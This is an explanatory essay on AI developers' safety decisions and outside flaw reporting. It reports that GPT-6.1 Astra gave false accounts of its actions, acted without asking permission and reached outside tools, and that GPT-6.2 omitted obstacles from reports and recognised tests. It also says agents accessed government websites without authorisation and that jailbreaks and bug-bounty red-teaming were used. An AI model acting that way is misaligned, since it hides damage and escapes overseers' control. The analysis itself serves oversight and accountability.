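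OpenAI relied on age-prediction software to keep minors out of erotic chats, but at one point the software misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Roughly 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so the same error rate across all of them would have given about 12 million minors access. This estimate includes many who would never have asked for an erotic chat, and it leaves out teenagers who would have deliberately bypassed the check, for instance by using a parent's account.

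OpenAI replied that its age prediction met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both points may be true, but they don't address the number of minors misclassified. To reduce that number to 100,000, OpenAI would have needed to cut its error rate from 12% to 0.1%. It could also have treated every doubtful user as a minor, but this would have shut out many adults.

In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode without setting a new date, but maintained that it would still release it. The company said it wanted to concentrate on products that mattered to more users, and that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which draws on the Financial Times. The company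 now wanted to wait for long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

Technical problems seem to explain OpenAI's missed launch date better than the council's opposition does. The council's members had opposed the plan unanimously and had some good arguments, but OpenAI heard their objections in January and carried on. Besides the age check, engineers were struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of sexual abuse, and OpenAI itself cited technical trouble when it announced the delay.

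Staff and investors seem to have mattered more in the later decision to shelve the project. Employees had warned about compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and the loss of real relationships, and they questioned whether erotica fitted the company's mission. Investors thought the possible reward was too small for the risk. OpenAI was also shifting its attention to productivity tools, so adult mode was competing with work that looked more profitable.

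The council may still have had an indirect effect. The Journal made the council's opposition public after the March postponement and before the project was shelved, and investors would not want a phrase like "sexy suicide coach" in a headline. OpenAI's stated reason for waiting, uncertainty about emotional attachment, is also similar to the council's main concern. But employees had raised much the same concern, so outsiders cannot tell whose warning persuaded management.

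### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model was meant to complete more complicated tasks with less human help. On 28 September the company announced that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

Researchers had found in internal tests that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had or had not done, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). They had also found problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model carried on with tasks when it should have asked permission, and it sometimes tried to reach outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Each problem makes the other worse.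 If a model deletes the wrong files and says so, the user can try to recover them, but a false report hides the damage.

OpenAI could see these as steps backwards because it had recently measured the same kinds of behaviour. In the GPT-6 Astra card, published that same month, it reported that the model was better than an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI had also started to require models to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use them widely. The GPT-4o testers had no comparable measurements or required tests to rely on.

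But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be cautious. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. In the week before the announcement, it paused training of its most advanced models. Altman and other industry leaders were calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes this background. OpenAI also had a reason to go ahead with the release. Its annual developer conference opened the day after the announcement, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that the company could have presented the model there, so giving it up was presumably a significant loss.

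Reporters disagreed about how final OpenAI's decision was. Beaumont called it a delay, The News International wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and Gangwar thought the model might still appear later. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* used the most cautious wording, saying that the company had chosen not to release it.

Scientists mostly welcomed the decision but did not want OpenAI to make it alone. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative called it "great news" that a company would stop a release over failed safety tests. He asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had reached its decision. He also warned against training a model to do better on the particular tests it had failed, since this might leave the underlying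 cause in place. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought talk of slowing down was beside the point and wanted governments to set enforceable limits.

Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared GPT-6.1 Astra to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison supports withholding this model, but it is less helpful for deciding which models to release, because GPT-6 Astra also misbehaved in some tests and OpenAI sold it. It is hard to decide how often a model can misbehave and still be released, and Baronchelli said that the published information did not show how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm. He was also concerned about groups of agents, which can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not reveal.

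The journalist Jasper Jackson (2026) gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, but argued that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

OpenAI's next release gives this argument some support. Fifty days after the announcement, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. On most alignment tests they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", a line quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. This is milder than reporting an action that never took place, and OpenAI disclosed it. Still, the company had withheld one model partly for inaccurate reports and soon afterwards released models whose reports were less complete than GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI compared GPT-6.2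 with GPT-6, so outsiders cannot easily tell how much better GPT-6.2 was than the withheld model.

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was more worried by evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra more often recognised when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in a test than in real use, a steady score could hide a decline. He concluded that OpenAI was losing ground. The scores alone cannot prove that, but his concern is a good reason not to treat a passed test as conclusive.

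### Why some warnings worked

Measurements alone did not settle these cases, and they seem to force a decision only when the company has agreed in advance what result it will not accept. OpenAI overruled the GPT-4o testers because the numbers were favourable. The 12% error rate for minors was alarming, but the company could defend it as normal for the industry. OpenAI had also measured the decline in GPT-6.2's reporting, and it launched the model anyway.

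The power to block a launch explains more about how OpenAI responded to warnings. Neither the GPT-4o testers nor the well-being council had this power, and OpenAI initially went ahead despite both groups' objections. By September 2026, the company had promised to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch and had alignment tests that could block one. The August slowdown also fits, because a formal limit required OpenAI to add safeguards before proceeding. But OpenAI had given this power to its own procedures and could change them.

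The effect of outside pressure is harder to separate from other factors. Investors probably did more than the council to stop adult mode. GPT-6.1 Astra failed its tests during a public argument about runaway agents, when a failed launch would have been especially embarrassing. The same results might have led to a different decision in a quieter month. The GPT-4o update came at a quieter time, but its testers also lacked a relevant test and the power to block the release, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pressure. These cases best support the view that a warning needs a limit agreed in advance and someone able to enforce it, and that outside pressure makes the company more willing to respect the limit.

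One company made all three decisions, and each became news. The press rarely reports it when a tester quietly persuades a manager to drop a bad update, so experts may succeed more often than these cases suggest.

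## Reporting harms from outside after release

Anyone can find a flaw in a released model, but most people who do have no contract with the developer and know nobody who works there. Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot for painkiller doses sometimes reads pounds as kilograms. She has to find out where to report the mistake, convince the company that its reporting process covers this kind of flaw, and show that the mistake happens regularly. If the chatbot runs on another company's model, that company may need to know too. Her report can get lost at any of these points.

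### Where to send a report

Much of the research on this problem comes from a group around Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that also campaigns for the changes it proposes. In his talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) described what people tend to do when they find a flaw in an AI system. Some keep quiet because they don't know whom to tell. Others email a single company, or post on social media before someone else takes the credit. A post may get the company's attention fastest, but it also alerts anyone who wants to exploit the flaw.

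In their 2026 paper on FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues identify three failures in how AI flaws are reported. Even experienced AI researchers struggle to find the right reporting channel. The channels are also incompatible, because each organisation collects different information and has its own categories of harm. Finally, organisations that receive a report don't normally pass it on, so the person who found the flaw has to notify every affected company.

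Anthropic's reporting channels, for example, can be confusing. The company runs a reward programme for security flaws and has a public form for one type of jailbreak. It also lists an email address for users with safety concerns, while its bounty policy gives a different address for much the same concerns. If the painkiller chatbot ran on Claude, the pharmacist should probably write to one of the two addresses, but it is hard to tell which.

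The FLARE-AI researchers compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, had 53. People are more likely to finish a short form, but it may leave out details the recipient needs to reproduce the flaw. Only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports. Only two recorded whether the reporter had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients considered this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

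Some evidence is legally risky to save or send. For example, if an image generator produces sexual images of children, a person who saves one as proof may be committing a crime, whatever their motive. Few of the systems included guidance on this.

### Which flaws companies accept

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security vulnerabilities. When OpenAI started one in 2023, it excluded problems with what its models say. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company explained that these were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to submit them through a separate form. This reasoning has some merit, because an engineer can often repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, whereas a model's tendency to invent facts has no single cause to remove.

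In March 2026, OpenAI opened a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for some problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). By late 2026, the main reward programmes at three large developers covered the following.

| Programme | What it accepts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Software vulnerabilities | Safety problems without a security vulnerability |
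| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account bans | Jailbreaks and most other breaches of content rules |
| Anthropic Bug Bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats | Narrower jailbreaks and other kinds of harm |
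| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines | Harmful content, which has separate channels |

None of these programmes obviously covers the pharmacist's report. Her best chance is an exception in OpenAI's safety programme, under which OpenAI may pay for flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Making the chatbot ask which unit a parent means would be such a remedy. A report that a model flatters people in distress, or gives worse medical answers in some languages, would be harder to fit under this exception because no one could say exactly what OpenAI should change.

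The rewards also favour security over safety. Quinn reported that OpenAI's safety programme opened with a maximum reward of $7,500, when the security maximum was $100,000. OpenAI raised its security rewards again in November, and an exceptional finding can now earn $172,000 with bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. Skilled testers who need the money will presumably look for security vulnerabilities rather than safety problems.

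Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays testers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of questions. Anthropic gives the testers it accepts free access to a version of its latest model and a set of harmful biological questions to try. The program focuses effort on a potentially catastrophic danger, but people who report everyday harms, which they can do by email, receive no reward.

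Developers also have practical reasons to keep these programmes narrow. OpenAI accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time, so that its engineers don't spend time investigating flukes. An attack that works one time in three falls below this threshold, but would still catch more than 3,000 people if a criminal tried it on 10,000. The volume of reports is a growing problem, because AI can write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. The software platform GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic reserves the right to close theoretical reports written by AI, and requires every reporter to supply a working demonstration.

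### What counts as proof: the DEF CON trial

In August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research organisation, ran a trial at DEF CON, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas, inviting reports of almost anything its language model OLMo did wrong. Over two days, 495 people looked for flaws. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results from the viewpoint of the people who judged the reports.

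The organisers first wrote a model card, a document stating what OLMo was for and how well it performed. They made its claims too ambitious so that participants would have plenty to disprove. Participants had to show that one of these claims was false. The judges, drawn from the institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. The software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't hide the cases in which the model had behaved well.

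Participants submitted 200 reports. The judges returned most at the first stage, usually because the participant had shown one bad answer of a kind the model was already known to produce. A language model gives varying answers to the same question, so a single failure doesn't show how often it fails. In the painkiller case, a screenshot of one wrong dose would be weak evidence. If the pharmacist asked the model for doses for 200 children and got 30 wrong answers, she would have measured an error rate of 15%, and the company could repeat her test after fixing the model.

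This frustrated many participants, who were used to ordinary security work, where one successful break-in is enough. During the first day, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single failure and $500 for a systematic one. Participants then produced jailbreaks in bulk to collect the $50, so by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying it for jailbreaks. One security engineer complained about both rules, but after several conversations with the judges he learned to build a systematic case. He earned $2,350, almost a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out.

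This suggests that outsiders can learn to write useful reports quickly. But the hackers had a help desk and judges in the same room, and McGregor and colleagues concluded that the event would have failed without such help. An ordinary developer would have to provide this help online, to strangers, in many languages. The judges could also consult legal experts, and they thought they could handle every report partly because the hackers had such similar backgrounds. Reports from doctors, teachers and farmers would need a much wider range of reviewers.

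The trial revealed real problems. While judging reports, the panel discovered that it had set up OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, more permissively than intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it triggered a new prompt telling OLMo to refuse, but OLMo could still answer. A guaranteed refusal would have been safer. Participants could not see this setup, and users of commercial products usually can't see such details either.

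Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card seemed to endorse legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was false. In response, the institute changed the model card to rule out this use. McGregor and colleagues thought this would substantially reduce the risk of responsible users citing invented judgments in court, as some lawyers had done. That seems optimistic, since few people read a model card before asking a question. The change also shifts responsibility to lawyers who rely on OLMo's advice, because they are now using the model against its stated purpose. The developers did not change the model during the event, but they expected to use the reports in later versions.

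### Telling the other companies

A flaw in one model often appears in others, because developers train them in similar ways. If a jailbreak works on both ChatGPT and Claude, and the finder tells only OpenAI, Anthropic's users remain exposed. Companies that build products on either model may also need a warning. Until it replaced its disclosure policy in May, Anthropic asked people to submit a separate report to each affected organisation (Anthropic, 2026). This was sensible advice for a single report, but it left a volunteer to do all the work of notifying those organisations.

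In 2025, 34 experts in computing, law and security proposed adapting the software industry's approach to reporting flaws for use with AI. Longpre and Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. People would file a standard report naming the system, the policy it broke and the steps for reproducing the flaw. Reports of bad answers would include statistics on how often they occur. Each developer would run a disclosure programme covering safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and let people report anonymously. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, from training data suppliers to app makers.

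The proposed center would also decide when to tell the public about a flaw. The timing matters because a good flaw report includes instructions for causing the failure. If OpenAI fixes a jailbreak in a week and the finder then publishes it, a company that has the same flaw and needs a month to fix it is exposed for the other three weeks. But users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. Longpre and Appel want the center to set a delay for sensitive flaws and to consider requests for more time. This seems better than leaving the decision to the developer, which has a reputation to protect, or to a researcher who wants to publish first.

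FLARE-AI puts part of this plan into practice. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the software stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are compulsory, but an expert can fill in up to 30. The reporter can then download the report or choose developers, government agencies and databases for the software to send it to. FLARE-AI's servers don't have to store a copy, which makes the system a less attractive target for thieves.

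Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, about a form for reporting flaws. Security researchers also tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. They complained that some terms were ambiguous and that they couldn't answer "unknown", and the designers fixed these problems. Academics pointed out that flattery may do little harm to each user but a great deal across millions of people, so the form now has separate ratings for individual and social harm.

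These sessions improved the form, but they don't show that it gets flaws fixed. The researchers had not yet compared FLARE-AI with existing systems on how many people report flaws or how quickly companies sort the reports. FLARE-AI could also make the volume problem worse. Some testers warned that near-identical reports could flood the system, and the software can send a false report to dozens of organisations.

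### What the law requires

The European Union and California require developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

Under the code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious damage to someone's health. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news stories, research papers and social media, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report one. If a child died after a wrong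 dose, a signatory whose model ran the chatbot might have to report it within ten days. A near miss, such as the mother reading the packet in time, would probably not need to be reported.

The code also protects some critics. Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access to their models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators must follow certain rules, such as those on private data. A developer normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days. But this part of the code concerns large-scale dangers, and developers set the criteria for choosing the evaluators, so it is less clear that someone with an ordinary account is protected.

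California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a smaller set of incidents, which would not include a child's overdose caused by confusion over units. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that leads to injury or death, a model escaping its developer's control and hurting someone, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

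SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents. It also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers. But neither the law nor the EU code requires a developer to fix the flaw the pharmacist found, or even to reply to her.

### What criticism can cost the critic

The best-known dispute over criticism of language models began in 2020, when Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender and others. They argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from training data too big to check, and produce fluent text that people mistake for a sign of understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

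Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had reviewed it and what they had objected to, and wrote that if Google did not tell her, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

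Jeff Dean, then head of Google AI, gave the company's account in a message to staff. He wrote that Google had received the paper only a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks for review. He said the paper also ignored relevant research, such as work on making models more efficient and reducing their bias. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google did not apply the two-week rule consistently. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later apologised that her departure had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, and promised to review what had happened.

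Dean's scientific objections may have had some merit, but authors normally just add missing references, so a demand for withdrawal is much harder to justify on those grounds. How Gebru left is more contested, because she had set conditions for staying. In February 2021 Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader and a co-author, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper appeared the following month with a note that an employer had made some of its authors remove their names.

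People outside a company don't risk their jobs in this way, but they can lose access to the system they are studying. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service at several leading companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Midjourney, prohibited much of the testing needed to find safety flaws. A user who tried to make a model produce hate speech in order to report it broke the same rule as one who wanted to publish it. The company could close either user's account, often without explaining why.

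The researchers knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were fair. They did describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of their co-authors, who found that the image generator Midjourney would closely imitate copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly, without warning or a stated reason, and the lost subscriptions can add up to hundreds of dollars. The company's position has to be inferred from its terms, in which it threatened users whose deliberate copyright infringement cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Midjourney could argue that Southen was doing what it prohibited, but he was copying the pictures to show that the product could do it, and suspending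 him didn't fix the product.

OpenAI made a similar complaint in court. The New York Times had sued it for copyright infringement, citing as evidence articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products, using deceptive prompts that violated its terms, and that it had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The number of attempts is relevant to how often ordinary users would see copied articles. Calling the tests hacking is more worrying for researchers, because audits normally involve large numbers of unusual prompts.

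It is difficult to measure how much research these risks prevent. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people. Yet in the longer paper they wrote with colleagues, they acknowledged that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Their evidence came from informal conversations with people who had done the research anyway, so it would have missed anyone who had given up altogether. Some of the people they spoke to reported choosing milder subjects, such as text instead of images, to avoid trouble.

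In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal and a technical safe harbor. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The technical one would protect testers' accounts, either by having universities or nonprofits vet researchers in advance or by giving them a transparent appeal after a suspension. The company would no longer be the sole judge of good faith. Criminals would gain little, because testers who broke the rules or the law would lose the protection. The proposal could not protect anyone from prosecution, since a company cannot waive the criminal law.

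OpenAI extended its safe harbor to some academic safety research after reading a draft by researchers, who found the new wording ambiguous. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any organisation can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It builds on a US Justice Department policy against prosecuting good-faith security research, which CyberScoop dates to four years earlier.

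Researchers who report harms still have only patchy protection. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against security researchers who follow its bounty policy, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether they acted in good faith. The policy contains no promise about their accounts, and the programme doesn't cover what Claude says. Testers in Anthropic's jailbreak programme get authorised access, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. The company has a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret while it could help someone make biological weapons, but a weaker one after the fix.

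A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about children's doses is unlikely to lose her account. A toxicologist who tests whether it will help a poisoner is at greater risk, because her prompts look just like a poisoner's.

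## The argument that the harm is only misuse

If a toxicologist publishes results from testing a chatbot, the developer can reply that she misused it to get them. Developers have made this argument about very different events. Yann LeCun said that people had misused Galactica to make it write nonsense, xAI blamed "adversarial hacking" for output from its chatbot Grok, and OpenAI's lawyers argued in court that a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had misused the company's chatbot.

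"Misuse" can mean at least five things: the critic provoked the output, few users do the same, the rules forbid it, the user is to blame, or the harm could have happened without the tool. Each claim needs different evidence, and a company that is right about one may be wrong about the others.

### What would make each claim true

A developer can fairly say that a critic provoked a bad answer if ordinary questions don't produce it. Suppose a journalist gets a chatbot that advises parents on painkillers to recommend ten times the safe dose, but only by asking it to play a murderous doctor in a film. The company could test its defence by giving the chatbot 3,000 plainly worded questions from parents. If none produced an overdose, that would be good evidence for the defence but not proof. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero failures in 3,000 tries is still consistent with a true rate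 of about one in 1,000. If a million parents asked each week, that could mean 1,000 dangerous answers a week. A few real parents' chats containing the same overdose would refute the company's claim. Even if the company is right, it has a flaw to fix, because a poisoner can copy the journalist's trick. But it can treat the flaw as a security problem and need not alarm every parent.

Outsiders can seldom check the claim that few users do something, because the developer holds the record of what people ask. A random sample of real conversations would provide strong evidence. If the claim is true, the developer has a reason to prefer a narrow fix to a restriction on everybody. But it can't conclude that the harm is small until it multiplies the rate by the number of users and considers how badly each of them could be hurt.

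Anyone can check whether the terms of service forbid a use. But the argument that the harm is only misuse is much weaker if the company advertises the product for that use, never enforces the rule, or sells a product whose answers encourage people to break it. A clear rule gives the company grounds to close an account, but it does not make the product safe. Some rules are also unlikely to change what people do. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about their despair is not thinking about the terms of service.

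A user is to blame if they understood what they were doing, chose it freely, and either meant the harm or didn't care about it. Evidence that the user was a child, was ill or had believed a false answer counts against blaming them. Two parties can share the blame. A fraudster who robs a pensioner with a cloned voice is guilty, but the developer may still have been careless in letting anyone clone a voice from a short recording. Blaming the fraudster doesn't protect the next pensioner, so the developer still has to decide whether to restrict the tool.

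To test the last claim, a researcher could give one group a chatbot and another a search engine, then see whether both get equally far in the same time. If they do, restricting the chatbot would prevent little harm, and the developer should spend its effort elsewhere. Evidence that the chatbot makes the harm quicker, cheaper or more persuasive would refute the claim. The claim fails in the case of the painkiller dose, because a parent without the chatbot would probably have read the correct dose on the packet.

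### Effort and foreseeability

A useful test of a misuse defence is how much time and skill it takes to get the harmful output. A jailbreak that takes a specialist two days supports the developer, while a dangerous answer to one plain question does not. Long conversations are harder to judge, because a tester would have to work hard to reproduce one, but a lonely teenager can reach the same point over thousands of messages without trying to defeat any safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content because the software that rates content had underestimated its severity.

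Another test is whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, which can mean foreseeing that a particular person will do harm or that some users will. OpenAI relied on the first meaning after a woman sued it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. That may justify not alerting the police about him, but it is a weak defense of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them are violent and some are suicidal.

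A company's rules are evidence of what it foresaw, because it has to think of a use before banning it. A developer that cites its ban on self-harm will therefore struggle to argue that self-harm was unforeseeable.

### What 0.15% of ChatGPT's users means

A third test is how many people a small percentage represents. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The post does not give the total number of users, but Dataconomy (2025) put it at more than 800 million a week, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

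| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

These figures can't be added together because some people show more than one sign. OpenAI also warned that its estimates might change substantially, because small differences in method have a large effect on measurements of something so rare.

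The 1.2 million are the people for whom a bad answer could matter most, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many of them would have had suicidal thoughts anyway, and some may have received a kind answer and a helpline number when they had nobody else to talk to. If ChatGPT answered 1% of them badly, that would be 12,000 people a week, and 0.1% would be 1,200. OpenAI estimated that its latest changes had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not publish the rate itself, so outsiders can't tell which of these hypothetical percentages is closer to the truth.

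At a company this size, then, the problem can be serious even if it is true that "few users do this." At a start-up with 10,000 weekly users, the same percentage would be 15 people.

### How clinicians graded the answers

OpenAI said that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had helped with the October update. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult prompts, and others rated the model's answers or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists judged whether more than 1,800 answers to serious mental health situations were desirable. They compared the updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with the older GPT-4o.

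The clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer in conversations suggesting emotional reliance, and 39% fewer in those involving other severe symptoms, such as psychosis. These are relative improvements, so they don't show how much danger remains. A fall from 40 bad answers in 100 to 19 and a fall from four to two would both count as a reduction of about half.

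The clinicians also disagreed with each other fairly often. Their verdicts matched between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for coin tosses. Some disagreement is expected, because professionals differ over how directly to question a person in distress and when to send them elsewhere. This means a developer cannot reduce good care to a single list of correct replies.

In an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 also complied with OpenAI's standards more often, in 91% of conversations, up from 77% for the version released in August. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a separate set of long conversations, where it had acknowledged weaknesses that summer.

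All of these results come from OpenAI, which sells the product and wrote the definitions of a good answer, although it asked outside experts to review them. Still, the results are evidence against treating the problem as one of misuse. After OpenAI retrained the model, it gave roughly half as many bad answers to the same kinds of message. The users hadn't changed, so a good part of the fault must have been in the model.

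### The eating disorder tests

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, prompted an earlier version of this argument in August 2023 with *AI and Eating Disorders*. Its researchers tested ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Snapchat's My AI with 20 prompts each, asking for harmful diet and body-image advice. They then repeated the tests with jailbreaks and ran a third set of prompts on three image generators.

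| Test | Prompts | Share producing harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, plain prompts | 60 | 23% |
| Chatbots, with jailbreaks | 60 | 67% |
| Image generators | 60 | 32% |
| All together | 180 | 41% |

The group's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said companies had released untested and unsafe models and that harm would inevitably result. Snapchat replied that getting past My AI's protections took "persistent techniques" and did not reflect how people used it. Google called Bard experimental and encouraged people to check its answers and consult a doctor. OpenAI said it did not want anyone to use its models for advice on self-harm, but conceded that its systems could not always detect what a user intended.

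Snapchat had the best case for blaming misuse, because My AI gave harmful answers only to jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards. The same defence would not have worked for ChatGPT or Bard, which gave all the harmful answers to plain prompts, the kind anybody might type. The widely quoted figure of 41% doesn't show this difference because it combines both kinds of prompt.

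Google's advice to consult a doctor is poorly suited to people with eating disorders, who may be hiding the illness from doctors. The researchers also found that most of the harmful chatbot answers already came with a warning, and that members of an eating disorder forum with more than 500,000 users were using AI tools to make diet plans. The forum finding is evidence that people at risk were asking such questions themselves, although it does not show how many. OpenAI's point about intention is better, because a recovering patient, a worried parent and a person in the middle of an illness can all ask which foods have the fewest calories.

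The group returned to the subject in October 2025 with *The Illusion of AI Safety*. It sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful, against 52 of GPT-4o's. The test used different prompts from the 2023 one and covered only OpenAI's models. OpenAI objected that the researchers had tested the models through its API, without the extra safeguards in ChatGPT, and that the results did not reflect an update made in early October.

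Two weeks later, OpenAI published the verdicts of clinicians who preferred GPT-5 to GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily contradict the campaigners' findings, because the clinicians graded the updated GPT-5 and the campaigners had tested the earlier version. OpenAI's own automated tests also found many failures in that earlier version, so the campaigners may well have been right about the model they tested. OpenAI's objection about the API is fair for ChatGPT, but it is less reassuring about other companies' apps, which use the API and may add no safeguards.

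### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They claim in their *First Amended Complaint* that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger, and that the company was negligent. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical instructions and offered to help him write a suicide note. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that they also allege in the lawsuit that ChatGPT mentioned suicide about six times as often as he did, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages.

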